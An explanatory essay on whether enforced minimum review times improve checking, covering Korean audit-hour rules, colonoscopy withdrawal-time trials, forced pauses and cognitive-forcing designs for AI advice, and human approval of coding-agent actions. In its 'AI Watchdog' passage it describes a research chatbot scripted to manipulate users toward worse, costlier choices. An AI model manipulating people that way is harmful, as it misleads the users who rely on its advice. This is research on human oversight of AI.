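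Jeong Do-jin, a business professor at Chung-Ang University, told Asia Economy that auditors who are guaranteed a minimum time have no incentive to compete on quality, and suggested setting an end date for the rule. But the guarantee could also protect quality, since auditors who can't win clients by offering a shorter audit have one less reason to cut corners. Which effect is larger depends on whether clients can tell a good audit from a quick one, which is doubtful because there are few good measures of audit quality.

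The institute has made the formula more flexible over time. According to Asia Economy's *Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants Announces Finalization*, the 2025 version lets auditors account for what they have learned in earlier years and the time digital tools save them. Without this allowance, a minimum based on how long audits used to take would make firms log hours that software had made unnecessary.

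### Who does the work, and when

Kim and Jeong found no sign that an hour from an experienced partner is worth several from a trainee. Extra hours went with about the same improvement whether or not directors or qualified accountants had taken on a larger share of the work. Kim and Jeong suggest that firms short of staff may have moved senior people over from other kinds of work, or hired people who hadn't audited for years.

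Their estimate was too imprecise to settle the question. A larger share for directors could more than double the apparent benefit of extra hours or cancel nearly all of it. The test also used only the 952 companies that had improved.

Timing seemed to matter more. Extra hours went with about three times as much improvement where auditors had also shifted a larger share of their time to the quarterly and half-yearly reviews. Reviewing accounts during the year could help because auditors find problems while there is time to investigate them, and because it moves work out of the rush after the financial year ends. Kim and Jeong cite an American study in which companies audited in the busy season had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to hit their earnings targets.

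Year-round work doesn't suit every client, though. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *How hours allocated to year-round auditing procedures affect audit quality*, studied Korean companies from 2014 to 2018. At first they found no link between the share of hours spent during the year and audit quality. After accounting for how likely each company's accounts were to contain serious misstatements, they found that a larger share during the year generally went with better audits. At high-risk companies, however, quality improved only when auditors spent a larger share of their time at year end.

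The researchers think that early work at risky companies takes time from essential checks at the end. That makes sense if managers are tempted to alter figures once they know they will miss a target, because an auditor who did most of the testing in September would have looked too soon. A rule that sets only total hours can't distinguish between these two kinds of client.

### Signing off work that nobody did

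An auditor under a tight budget can also save time by marking a test as complete without doing it, which is called premature sign-off. Suppose a trainee has to check 100 invoices and would normally catch half of the errors. If the trainee checks only 50 and signs off the rest, the chance of finding at least one error falls from 39% to 22%. The file still records all 100 invoices as tested, with no problems in the 50 the trainee skipped, so a supervisor who reads only the file will be too confident in the result.

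Other staff respond to the same pressure by finishing the work in their own time and not recording those hours. Premature sign-off makes logged hours overstate the checking done, while unrecorded overtime makes them understate it. Both practices keep the log close to the budget, so two audits with identical hours may have received very different amounts of attention. The Korean studies relied on reported hours, so they couldn't detect either practice.

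Allowing more hours for an audit could make staff less tempted to skip tests, but it could also encourage them to stretch the work to fill the time. Kim and Jeong acknowledge that the extra hours may improve quality little if auditors work them only to satisfy the standard.

Budget pressure is rising again in South Korea, where audit firms are competing for clients, who expect lower fees because auditors now use AI. The Financial Services Commission worries that quality will suffer. In October 2026, it announced that it would examine the accounts of companies whose audit hours had dropped sharply (박, 2026, *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토*).

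A regulator could use a fall in audit hours to decide which companies' accounts to inspect. This requires weaker evidence than setting a minimum number of hours, because short audits need only be correlated with missed errors, not cause them. To test for that correlation, the regulator would also need to inspect similar companies whose audit hours had stayed the same, since a close inspection might find as many misstatements there.

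## Does an enforced minimum time improve detection in colonoscopy?

Researchers have much better evidence about minimum times in colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, than in auditing. South Korea introduced its audit standard for listed companies all at once, and nobody could count the misstatements that auditors missed. In colonoscopy, doctors log how long they spend looking, guidelines set a minimum, and several trials have randomly assigned patients to shorter or longer inspections. In some of these trials, patients had two inspections in a row, which revealed many of the growths that doctors missed the first time.

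In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes the instrument to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the bowel wall while pulling it back out. Withdrawal time is how long the withdrawal takes. Doctors mainly look for adenomas, growths that are harmless at first but can turn into cancer. They usually remove any polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) as soon as they see it, and a pathologist later determines whether it was an adenoma.

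The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma, not the share of adenomas the doctor finds. Finding one of a patient's four adenomas therefore counts the same as finding all four.

A back-to-back examination comes closer to measuring what doctors overlook:

miss rate = adenomas found only on the second look ÷ adenomas found on either look

If the first look finds eight adenomas and the second finds two more, the miss rate is 20%. The true rate is higher, because this calculation leaves out adenomas missed on both looks. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* (Rex, 2023) describes the first large study of this kind, from 1997. Doctors missed 24% of adenomas overall, and their individual miss rates ranged from 17% to 48%.

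### The correlation behind the six-minute standard

In 2002, an American task force recommended that doctors average at least six to ten minutes when withdrawing the colonoscope from patients without polyps. Rex says the evidence for this was minimal. It came from the two doctors with the lowest miss rates in the 1997 study, who took roughly eight minutes or longer.

Better evidence came from a private practice in Rockford, Illinois. *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay, Vicari and colleagues, 2006) compared 12 experienced doctors who screened 2,053 patients. In procedures where no polyps were removed, the doctors' withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged at least six minutes found growths, mostly adenomas, in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors. Two American medical societies then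 recommended a minimum of six minutes.

Barclay and colleagues called their study preliminary and said others needed to work out what it meant for practice. Slower doctors may have found more because they looked behind folds and washed away debris, which takes time. A doctor who does neither could follow a six-minute rule by pulling the instrument out more slowly.

An Israeli study of 31,780 colonoscopies from 2025 found a similar pattern among many more doctors (Khader, Artoul and colleagues, 2026, *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*). Doctors found adenomas in 7.7% of the shortest quarter of examinations and 36.5% of the longest quarter. But removing polyps lengthens an examination, much as recording a cancer lengthens a mammogram reading.

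To avoid this problem, Khader and colleagues timed each doctor only in examinations without polyps or tissue samples, then calculated how often that doctor found adenomas across all patients. The table divides the examinations into four groups by the doctor's usual pace.

| Doctors' average inspection time | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| 3.6 minutes | 14.2% |
| 5.6 minutes | 20.9% |
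| 6.9 minutes | 23.0% |
| 8.6 minutes | 22.1% |

The fastest and slowest groups now differ by eight percentage points instead of 29. Doctors who averaged less than about four minutes found far fewer adenomas, but those who averaged more than seven minutes found no more than those who averaged just under seven.

Khader and colleagues also compared examinations by the same doctor, and longer ones were still more likely to find an adenoma. They treat this as evidence that differences between doctors don't explain the link. But the recorded times included any time spent removing polyps, so this comparison can't show that the same doctor finds more by searching for longer.

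Patients of slower doctors may also be less likely to develop cancer. *Longer Withdrawal Time Is Associated With a Reduced Incidence of Interval Cancer* (2015) matched 76,810 screening examinations by 51 Minnesota doctors with the state cancer registry to find cancers diagnosed within the next five and a half years. According to NEJM Clinician, these cancers were significantly less common when doctors had longer average withdrawal times, but not when they had higher adenoma detection rates. This is good evidence that withdrawal time can help identify doctors who miss important lesions, but it doesn't show that enforcing a minimum time would change how many they miss.

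### Telling doctors to slow down

Several hospitals and practices have tried to slow their doctors down, and the results differ sharply.

After seeing their own results, the Rockford doctors set themselves a minimum withdrawal time of eight minutes. Barclay and colleagues (2008) report in *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection during screening* that the doctors also adopted dedicated inspection techniques. According to NEJM Clinician, they aimed to spend two minutes on each segment of the bowel.

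*Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Sawhney, Cury and colleagues, 2008) describes a simpler policy, in which an American academic centre asked all 42 of its doctors to spend at least seven minutes on withdrawal. Another American hospital adopted a six-minute minimum in January 2008. *Effect of simply recording colonoscopy withdrawal time on polyp and adenoma detection* (2010) describes a third centre, where doctors only had to start recording their times. The table also includes a small 2007 study in which doctors tried to extend very quick withdrawals to six minutes.

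| What changed | Pace at the start | Finds before | Finds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-minute minimum with inspection techniques | 6.3 minutes on average | Adenomas or similar growths in 23.5% of patients | 34.7% |
| Attempt to reach six minutes | 4.2 minutes on average | Adenomas in 23.7% of patients | 33.9% |
| Seven-minute minimum | 65% of examinations already complied | 0.48 polyps per examination | No significant increase |
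| Six-minute minimum | Nearly all examinations already complied | Polyps in 46.6% of patients | 48.2% (not significant) |
| Recording only | About 11 minutes, measured afterwards | Polyps in 37.7% of patients | 41.2% (not significant) |

Detection rose most where doctors had been spending much less time than the new target. In the small 2007 study, doctors averaged only 5.7 minutes, short of their target, but still found more adenomas.

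These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes, such as better equipment or different patients, could have contributed. The Rockford doctors also changed their technique, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra time. They had just learned how widely their detection rates varied, which might have made them more careful even without a protocol.

Sawhney and colleagues had the most data, 23,910 examinations. Compliance with the minimum time rose from 65% to almost 100%, but doctors found no more polyps of any size. The policy could have affected only about a third of examinations, since the rest already met the minimum. If doctors had found a fifth more polyps in that third, the overall average would have risen from 0.48 to about 0.51 per examination. A change that small is hard to detect in a before-and-after study, but a much larger benefit should have been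 visible.

Compliance figures can also be misleading if doctors report their own times. Kafetzis, Sodmann and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement*, compared doctors' estimates with frame-by-frame timing of 126 examinations at a German hospital. The estimates were off by 4.2 minutes on average. When the inspection took less than six minutes, doctors overestimated its length 88% of the time. Some of the error came from failing to subtract the time spent removing polyps, but estimates were off by 2.3 minutes on average even when doctors removed nothing. If a hospital relied on such estimates, its reported compliance could improve more than its actual inspection times.

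The researchers who studied the six-minute policy recommended making it mandatory, even though polyp detection had barely changed. They pointed out that doctors found polyps in 48.3% of examinations that took more than six minutes and only 20.9% of shorter ones. But as in the Israeli data, removing a polyp can make an examination longer. The percentages also imply that only about 3% of examinations were shorter than six minutes, so the policy could have lengthened very few.

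Recording times without setting a minimum may have led doctors to remove more harmless polyps. In samples of 100 patients with polyps from each period, the share with no adenomas on pathology rose from 27% to 36%. Multiplying the share with adenomas by the polyp detection rate for each period suggests that doctors found adenomas in about 28% of all patients before recording began and 26% afterwards. The samples were small, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Still, counting polyps alone would have made recording times look more useful than it probably was.

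Timing doctors seems to have helped more at a Swiss hospital where they were much faster. Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate*, secretly timed seven experienced doctors and then told them about it. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors took a median of 4.5 minutes when they didn't know they were being timed. Knowing they were being watched could have made them more careful as well as slower.

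### Trials that set the clock

Randomised trials can separate the effect of time from differences between doctors and patients. In one trial, four expert doctors inspected each section of the bowel twice before moving to the next. The first inspections took either three or six minutes in total, and the second took six. The number of extra adenomas in the table was calculated from the reported miss rates.

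| First look | Patients | Adenomas found per patient | Extra adenomas per patient on second look | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 48% |
| 6 minutes | 101 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 23% |

The totals are almost the same, at 1.06 and 1.04 adenomas per patient, so the two groups probably had similar numbers to find. The doctors who started with three minutes left more of them to be found on the second look.

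The adenoma detection rate alone would not have revealed the difference. It was 39.2% with three minutes and 40.6% with six, because the faster inspections usually found at least one adenoma in patients who had any and mostly missed additional ones.

These results fit the random-search model of the detection curve surprisingly well. Suppose a six-minute look leaves a share x of the findable adenomas unfound. A second six-minute look then finds x(1 − x) of the original number, so the measured miss rate should be

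x(1 − x) ÷ (1 − x²) = x ÷ (1 + x)

For a miss rate of 22.9%, x is about 0.30, so six minutes catches 70% of findable adenomas. On the same curve, three minutes catches 45% and nine minutes catches 84%. The curve predicts a miss rate of 46% for a three-minute look followed by a six-minute one, close to the 48% in the trial. The trial had only 200 patients, so the match could be partly luck.

Three minutes is much faster than most guidelines allow, so a more practical question is whether doctors should take longer than six. *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020) reports a trial in which 1,027 patients had either a six-minute or a nine-minute inspection. Doctors used a timer to adjust their speed. They found adenomas in 27.1% of patients in the six-minute group and 36.6% in the nine-minute group.

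Less experienced doctors benefited most. Their detection rate rose by 13 percentage points, from 23.5% to 36.8%, compared with 9.5 points for all doctors. One possible reason is that experienced doctors examine more of the bowel in six minutes, which would leave fewer adenomas to find in the extra three.

Doctors in the nine-minute group found at least one polyp in 58.0% of patients, compared with 47.8% in the six-minute group. The share of patients who had only polyps other than adenomas was almost the same in both groups, at 21.4% and 20.7%. The additional patients with polyps were therefore nearly all patients with adenomas, unlike in the study that tested only recording times.

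### A second look of unequal length

The same research group then ran a back-to-back trial of 733 people at 11 Chinese hospitals. According to The Hospitalist, some patients had a nine-minute look followed by a six-minute one, and the others had the reverse order. The miss rate was 14.5% when the nine-minute look came first and 36.6% when the six-minute one did.

That comparison makes the six-minute inspection look somewhat worse than it would if both groups had received the same second inspection. Patients who started with six minutes got a nine-minute second inspection, which is more likely to find what the first one missed than the six-minute second inspection the other group got.

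The detection curve from the earlier trial gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 findable adenomas, and an endoscopist finds 70% of the remaining ones in six minutes and 84% in nine.

| Order of the looks | Found first | Found second | Calculated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes, then 9 | 70 | 25 | 26% |
| 6 minutes, then 6 | 70 | 21 | 23% |
| 9 minutes, then 6 | 84 | 11 | 12% |

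In this example, the longer second look raises the miss rate of the six-minute inspection by about three percentage points. It can exaggerate a real difference but can't create one, because if a nine-minute look found no more than a six-minute one, the two orders would give the same miss rate.

The actual gap was 22 points, compared with 14 in the example. Doctors always knew which inspection they were doing, which may have widened the gap. A doctor who knows a nine-minute inspection will follow has less reason to worry about missing something in the first six minutes.

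In the first look alone, where the length of the second look doesn't affect the comparison, doctors found adenomas in 42.3% of patients examined for nine minutes and 33.5% of those examined for six. This gain of about nine percentage points is similar to the one in the earlier trial.

Doctors who already had high detection rates seemed to benefit too. Among those who normally found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients, the detection rate was 41% with nine minutes and 34.8% with six. The trial was too small to tell whether they gained less than other doctors.

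### Why the trials worked better than the policies

The trials compared two imposed speeds, not what happens when a hospital announces a minimum. A doctor who normally took eight minutes might have had to hurry in the six-minute group, which could explain part of the difference between the groups. A hospital where doctors already average eight minutes would probably gain much less from a nine-minute rule. On the curve from the first trial, going from six minutes to nine raises the share of findable adenomas caught from 70% to 84%, but going from eight to nine adds only about four percentage points.

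Pacing also affects where doctors spend their time. A doctor who has to reach seven minutes in total can rush through most of the bowel and then linger over the last stretch. The inspection would still meet the minimum, even though the doctor spent the extra time where it was least needed. A timer that guides the whole inspection makes this harder to do, as does a target of two minutes for each segment.

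The results of the nine-minute trial fit this explanation. In the deeper part of the bowel, where withdrawal begins, doctors found adenomas in 21.4% of patients in the nine-minute group and 11.9% in the six-minute group. That gain was as large as the one for the whole bowel. Rex notes that colonoscopy has consistently prevented fewer cancers on the right side of the bowel, which includes this part, than on the left.

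In another trial, reported by MDedge, researchers in Kansas City randomly assigned 226 patients to have the right side of the colon inspected for either less than three minutes or at least three minutes. Doctors found adenomas in 14% of the first group and 33% of the second. However, the first group had a maximum time instead of normal care, so the difference may partly reflect the harm of rushing.

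How much an inspection finds also depends on what the doctor does with the time. Rex describes good technique as looking behind folds, cleaning the bowel wall and inflating the bowel enough to see all of it. In one study, cleaning alone took up 17% of the procedure. Doing these things properly takes longer, but a doctor can slow down without doing them. That could explain why the Rockford protocol succeeded while the simpler seven-minute policy didn't. Laboratory participants who got "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly may have failed to improve for the same reason.

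Rex cites a study in which researchers recorded colonoscopies on video, first secretly and then with the doctors' knowledge. It showed that doctors generally understood good inspection technique but didn't always use it when they thought nobody was watching. A minimum time addresses this only indirectly, since a log of minutes can't show whether the doctor looked behind the folds.

A recent Japanese trial improved detection by changing where doctors looked, with little change in how long they took. The trial, described in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, used an eye tracker to follow each doctor's gaze. A high tone sounded when the doctor looked towards the edges of the screen, and a low one sounded otherwise. Doctors in the comparison group heard a constant tone wherever they looked.

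| | Usual inspection | Gaze guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| Average adenomas found per patient | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Gaze directed at the edges of the screen | 25.8% | 33.7% |
| Observation time | 8.0 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

Adenoma detection rose more than in either nine-minute trial, although the time difference was less than half a minute and not statistically significant. The benefit was concentrated among doctors who had previously spent little time looking at the edges. Similarly, in the letter searches, boxes around each item helped people more than looking again did.

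The extra adenomas found with guidance were mainly small or flat, and guidance didn't improve detection of adenomas 10 millimetres or larger. The doctors also knew when they were getting guidance, so some of the gain may have come from trying harder. All the timed trials have the same problem, because a doctor can't follow a nine-minute timer without knowing about it. Doctors may stay enthusiastic about careful inspection during a trial of a few months, but not under a permanent rule. A new policy can also bring a burst of enthusiasm, however, so this doesn't fully explain why the trials did better than the policies.

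### Do the extra adenomas matter?

A minimum time is worthwhile only if it prevents cancer, and the timed trials counted adenomas, most of which never become dangerous. In the trial of 733 people, the detection rate improved mainly because doctors found more flat and very small growths. But doctors also missed 46.9% of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, when they started with a six-minute look, compared with 5.3% when they started with nine minutes. The length of the second look inflates the first figure somewhat, and advanced adenomas are so uncommon that a few cases could change both percentages considerably.

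Rex cites research in which each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with about 3% fewer cancers after colonoscopy. If that relationship held for adenomas found through longer inspections, a rise of 9.5 points would reduce later cancers by about a quarter. But the research compared patients of different doctors. Doctors with high detection rates may also remove polyps more completely, and enforcing a minimum time wouldn't improve a doctor's removal technique. Ziad Gellad, a gastroenterologist at Duke University, told The Hospitalist that it was reasonable to conjecture from the trial results that there would be fewer cancers.

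Inspecting each patient for three more minutes adds five hours per 100 patients. In the first nine-minute trial, the extra time led doctors to find adenomas in 9.5 more patients per 100, which is about 32 added minutes for each additional patient with an adenoma. In the Israeli data, a whole colonoscopy took a median of 13 minutes, so a clinic that added three minutes to each one might have to hire more staff or turn some patients away. If those patients were never examined, the clinic could miss more adenomas than the extra time helped it find.

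### From six minutes to eight

Schoenfeld (2024), in *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*, reports that two American medical societies have raised their recommended average withdrawal time from six minutes to eight since the trials, partly because of the randomised evidence. The AGA recommends an average of at least six minutes, with nine as an aspirational target.

These standards apply to a doctor's average time in patients without polyps or biopsies, so doctors can spend less time on some patients and more on others, as patent examiners can with applications.

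Many doctors at the Israeli clinics would have to slow down to meet the eight-minute standard. Of the 107 doctors whose usual pace Khader and colleagues could measure, 64 averaged at least six minutes and only 20 averaged at least eight. An enforced minimum there would affect far more examinations than the policies at the American hospitals did.

It is unclear how much those doctors would gain by going from seven minutes to eight or nine. The Israeli doctors who already took that long found no more adenomas than those who took about seven. But in a study of 1,142 patients that excluded time spent cleaning the bowel and removing polyps, detection kept rising until about 13 minutes. In both cases doctors chose how long to look, so neither shows whether the same doctor would find more by slowing down. The nine-minute trials are better evidence on that point, but they used a timer, which a published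 average doesn't provide.

The American societies still don't treat withdrawal time as a priority measure. They want doctors judged mainly on what they find, including an adenoma detection rate of at least 35%. Rex recommends using a short withdrawal time as a warning sign when a doctor finds too few adenomas, and then correcting the doctor's technique. Gellad similarly says that timing "should not be a goal in and of itself". On this view, a doctor with a high detection rate and a six-minute average would have little reason to slow down, although the trial of 733 people suggests that even such doctors might find more if they did.

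## Do forced pauses in software make people check more carefully?

Software can enforce a minimum review time by blocking approval until that time has passed, whereas a hospital that sets a minimum inspection time has to trust its doctors to follow it. The simplest method is to keep the approval button inactive for a few seconds. A program can also delay its advice so that people look at the case themselves first, or require an action before approval, such as retyping a name or answering a question.

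Designers use these obstacles to counter two habits, one of which is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Many researchers call this overreliance. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people's final answers agreed with it nine of those times. They also felt more confident in those nine answers than in the other four.

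People also become habituated to warnings. After dismissing many harmless ones, they start dismissing new ones without reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same problem in people who supervise AI agents and calls it "approval fatigue".

Requiring reviewers to do something with the content, such as find the line that changed, should increase the time they spend paying attention, while an idle wait may not. The experiments only partly support this idea.

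### Delays on security warnings

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, recruited people online to try some games. One game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, asked them to install a program. About half of the 2,277 people who got that far saw Microsoft named as the publisher. The rest saw "Miicr0s0ft", a sign that the program might be malicious.

Some people saw an ordinary dialog. For others, moving the mouse to the install button made a yellow highlight spread to the publisher's name. A third version added a five-second lock on the button, and a fourth made people retype the name. Treating a refusal to install as a flag gives the d′ in the last column.

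| Dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% | 0.1 |
| Highlight | 43% | 70% | 0.7 |
| Highlight and five-second lock | 31% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Retyping the name | 32% | 60% | 0.7 |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the suspicious program almost as often as the genuine one. The highlight alone made them much better at telling the two apart. Adding the lock cut installations of the suspicious program by another 11 percentage points, but also cut installations of the genuine one by 10. The lock therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to install either program without making them better at telling the two apart. Each group had only about 95 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

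The lock seemed to make more people read the publisher's name. Of those who saw only the highlight, 34% installed the suspicious program and later couldn't pick out its publisher from a list, compared with 15% of those who also had to wait. Others apparently noticed the odd spelling and went ahead anyway. In pilot studies, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

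Although retyping the name is tied to the content, it led to almost the same choices as waiting with the name highlighted. People can copy a word without thinking about what it means. Of the 31 people who retyped the suspicious name and installed the program, eight failed to identify the name afterwards.

A second experiment compared a five-second lock with a ten-second one. This time the dialog asked for permission either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer, which is dangerous. The longer lock reduced approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, and of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. People were no better at remembering which permission the dialog had asked for. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so these figures are rough, but they don't suggest that the extra five seconds helped people tell the dangerous request from the harmless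 one.

Forced pauses looked more useful once people were used to the dialog. In a third experiment, 872 people answered the same dialog as many times as they could for up to five minutes. At first, one line of the dialog showed how many times they had answered it. Later, that line became an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The table shows how many people pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared.

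| Dialog | Followed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% |
| Line in bright warning colours | 15% |
| Highlight and five-second lock | 59% |
| Retyping the line | 73% |

In the first experiment, when people saw the dialog only once, warning colours worked nearly as well as the highlight. After repeated exposure, the colours made almost no difference. A lock may help at that point because it interrupts an automatic click. But the researchers didn't test the lock and the highlight separately, so it is unclear which of them made the difference. People with slow, annoying dialogs also had more reason to try the "No" button when it became active.

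Forced actions also get quicker with practice. One group had to drag the mouse across the text, which took a median of 37 seconds the first time and less than five after training. Varying a warning's appearance is another way to counter habituation. According to CIO's *How to make PC security alerts better* (2017), Anthony Vance of Brigham Young University found that small but noticeable changes made alerts harder to ignore.

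### Waiting before the advice appears

In the security dialogs, people could already see what they were approving when the wait began. A pause can also come earlier, before people see the machine's recommendation.

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it was slow. They suggested that a fast response may not be desirable when an algorithm helps with a decision as important as parole. However, judging an algorithm's accuracy is a different skill from catching a particular mistake.

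Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether a wait helps people catch wrong advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think:

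- They saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice.
- They answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

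| Questions | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design were right more than three times as often as people who saw the advice immediately, but still much less often than people with no AI. They also seem to have rejected more good advice, although that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was almost the same because the two effects nearly cancelled out.

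If both effects are real and stay the same size, forcing designs would lead to fewer correct answers overall whenever the AI is wrong less than about 21% of the time. These designs could still be worthwhile where bad advice is dangerous.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a plain wait may have worked as well as answering first. But fewer than 50 people used each design, too few to rule out large differences. During the 30-second wait, people could see the photograph but not the advice, so they could form their own opinion, as the researchers had hoped. No group saw the advice and then had to wait before answering, which is how an inactive approval button works.

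People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but were not significantly less willing to use them. Across all the designs, people tended to handle wrong advice best with the systems they trusted and liked least.

Working alone first takes time that people may not have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how long people had to write an essay and when they could use a language model. With enough time, those who got the model only late in the task made less one-sided arguments than those who never had it. When time was short, people may have got the model too late for it to help.

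### What do people do while a language model keeps them waiting?

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use the same language model for writing or advice. The model began to answer after two, nine or 20 seconds. The delay had no measurable effect on how many prompts people wrote or how often they copied the model's answers.

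Longer waits did make people rate the AI's answers as more thoughtful, at 6.1 out of seven compared with 5.8 among people who waited two seconds. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five said they had used the time productively, for example by rereading the instructions.

Tan and colleagues planted no errors, so their study can't show whether waiting helped people catch any. But it suggests that most people do little with an unexplained wait, and that waiting may make bad advice look better. The effect on trust probably depends on the task. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when it took longer to make them, apparently because they thought predicting should be easy for a machine.

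Pauses that people choose themselves aren't reliable evidence of checking either. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) analysed how people behaved while solving a quiz with a model's help. Only the groups that relied heavily on the model, nine people in all, had long idle spells before writing and revising a prompt. The researchers think these people were questioning the model's answers. But some raised their doubts with the model, and one reported that it "convinced me".

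### Questions people must answer before approving

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied a task similar to approving an AI agent's plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed when it chose one of the steps. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

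People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the what-if question. They also rejected the fewest sound plans, though that difference could be due to chance. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed the ranking of the groups. In it, the odds of a correct verdict were 55% lower with the assumptions question than with no question. People also did better on faulty plans than on sound ones, whereas the raw results showed the reverse. The researchers may have accidentally swapped correct and incorrect verdicts in this analysis. If so, the assumptions question did help, but the published results are inconclusive.

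People considered the what-if question more helpful, even though those who answered it accepted the most faulty plans. Average ratings of mental workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

Other recent experiments have been discouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them, for instance by steering them towards a worse and more expensive hotel. People with no protection followed the manipulative advice 72% of the time. The rate was 54% among those who saw a warning at the right moment, but 63% among those who also had to write a reply to the warning.

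The gap between the two warning groups could be due to chance, as each had only 30 people. Still, requiring a reply did not appear to help, although the researchers had expected it to work best. The results cover only manipulative advice, so they can't show whether the warning made people more discerning or just more suspicious.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested forced reflection in decisions about diabetes. People did not make significantly better decisions when they had to rate their own confidence and estimate the AI's, or when the AI asked them questions meant to make them think.

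Giving people less information to make them think harder may also be counterproductive. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected short texts. When an AI suggested a wrong answer, people given a partial explanation were less likely to accept it than people given none, and people given a full explanation were the least likely to accept it.

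Tasks are therefore not always better than waits. A task probably helps most when it directs people to the detail that reveals the error. In the first security experiment, the publisher's name was the only clue, and the highlight drew attention to it. A question about one step of a plan may not help people notice that another step is missing. None of these experiments compared an idle wait with a content-based task of the same length, using both good and bad advice, so the advantage of such tasks remains uncertain.

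### Pausing only when the AI is unsure

Frequent pauses may make people stop using a system. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals to tolerate them in areas such as healthcare and law, but says people typically abandon demanding systems in routine work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve decisions most.

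*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes using the AI's confidence to decide how much time people get for each case. Suppose someone has 20 minutes for 40 cases, and the AI is unsure about ten of them. The person could spend 60 seconds on each of those ten and 20 seconds on each of the rest, instead of 30 seconds on every case. This gives people longer to move away from the AI's suggestion when it is more likely to be wrong.

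The paper proves that this is the best way to divide the time, assuming people gain more from extra time when the AI's confidence is low. That depends on the AI's confidence being lower when it is more likely to be wrong. If the AI makes a mistake with high confidence, the policy gives people the least time to notice it.

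## How often do people catch a dangerous action by an AI agent?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, edit them and run commands on the user's computer. The user describes a task, and the model chooses an action. Software called a harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this loop can run hundreds of times in one session.

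Before some actions, the harness pauses and shows a permission prompt, which usually contains the text of the command. Zhong and colleagues reproduce one that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed after a user asked it to replace one word with another in a file. The prompt contained a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words. Besides approving the script, the user could tell Codex to stop asking about the editing command it used, which would also let it edit other files without asking.

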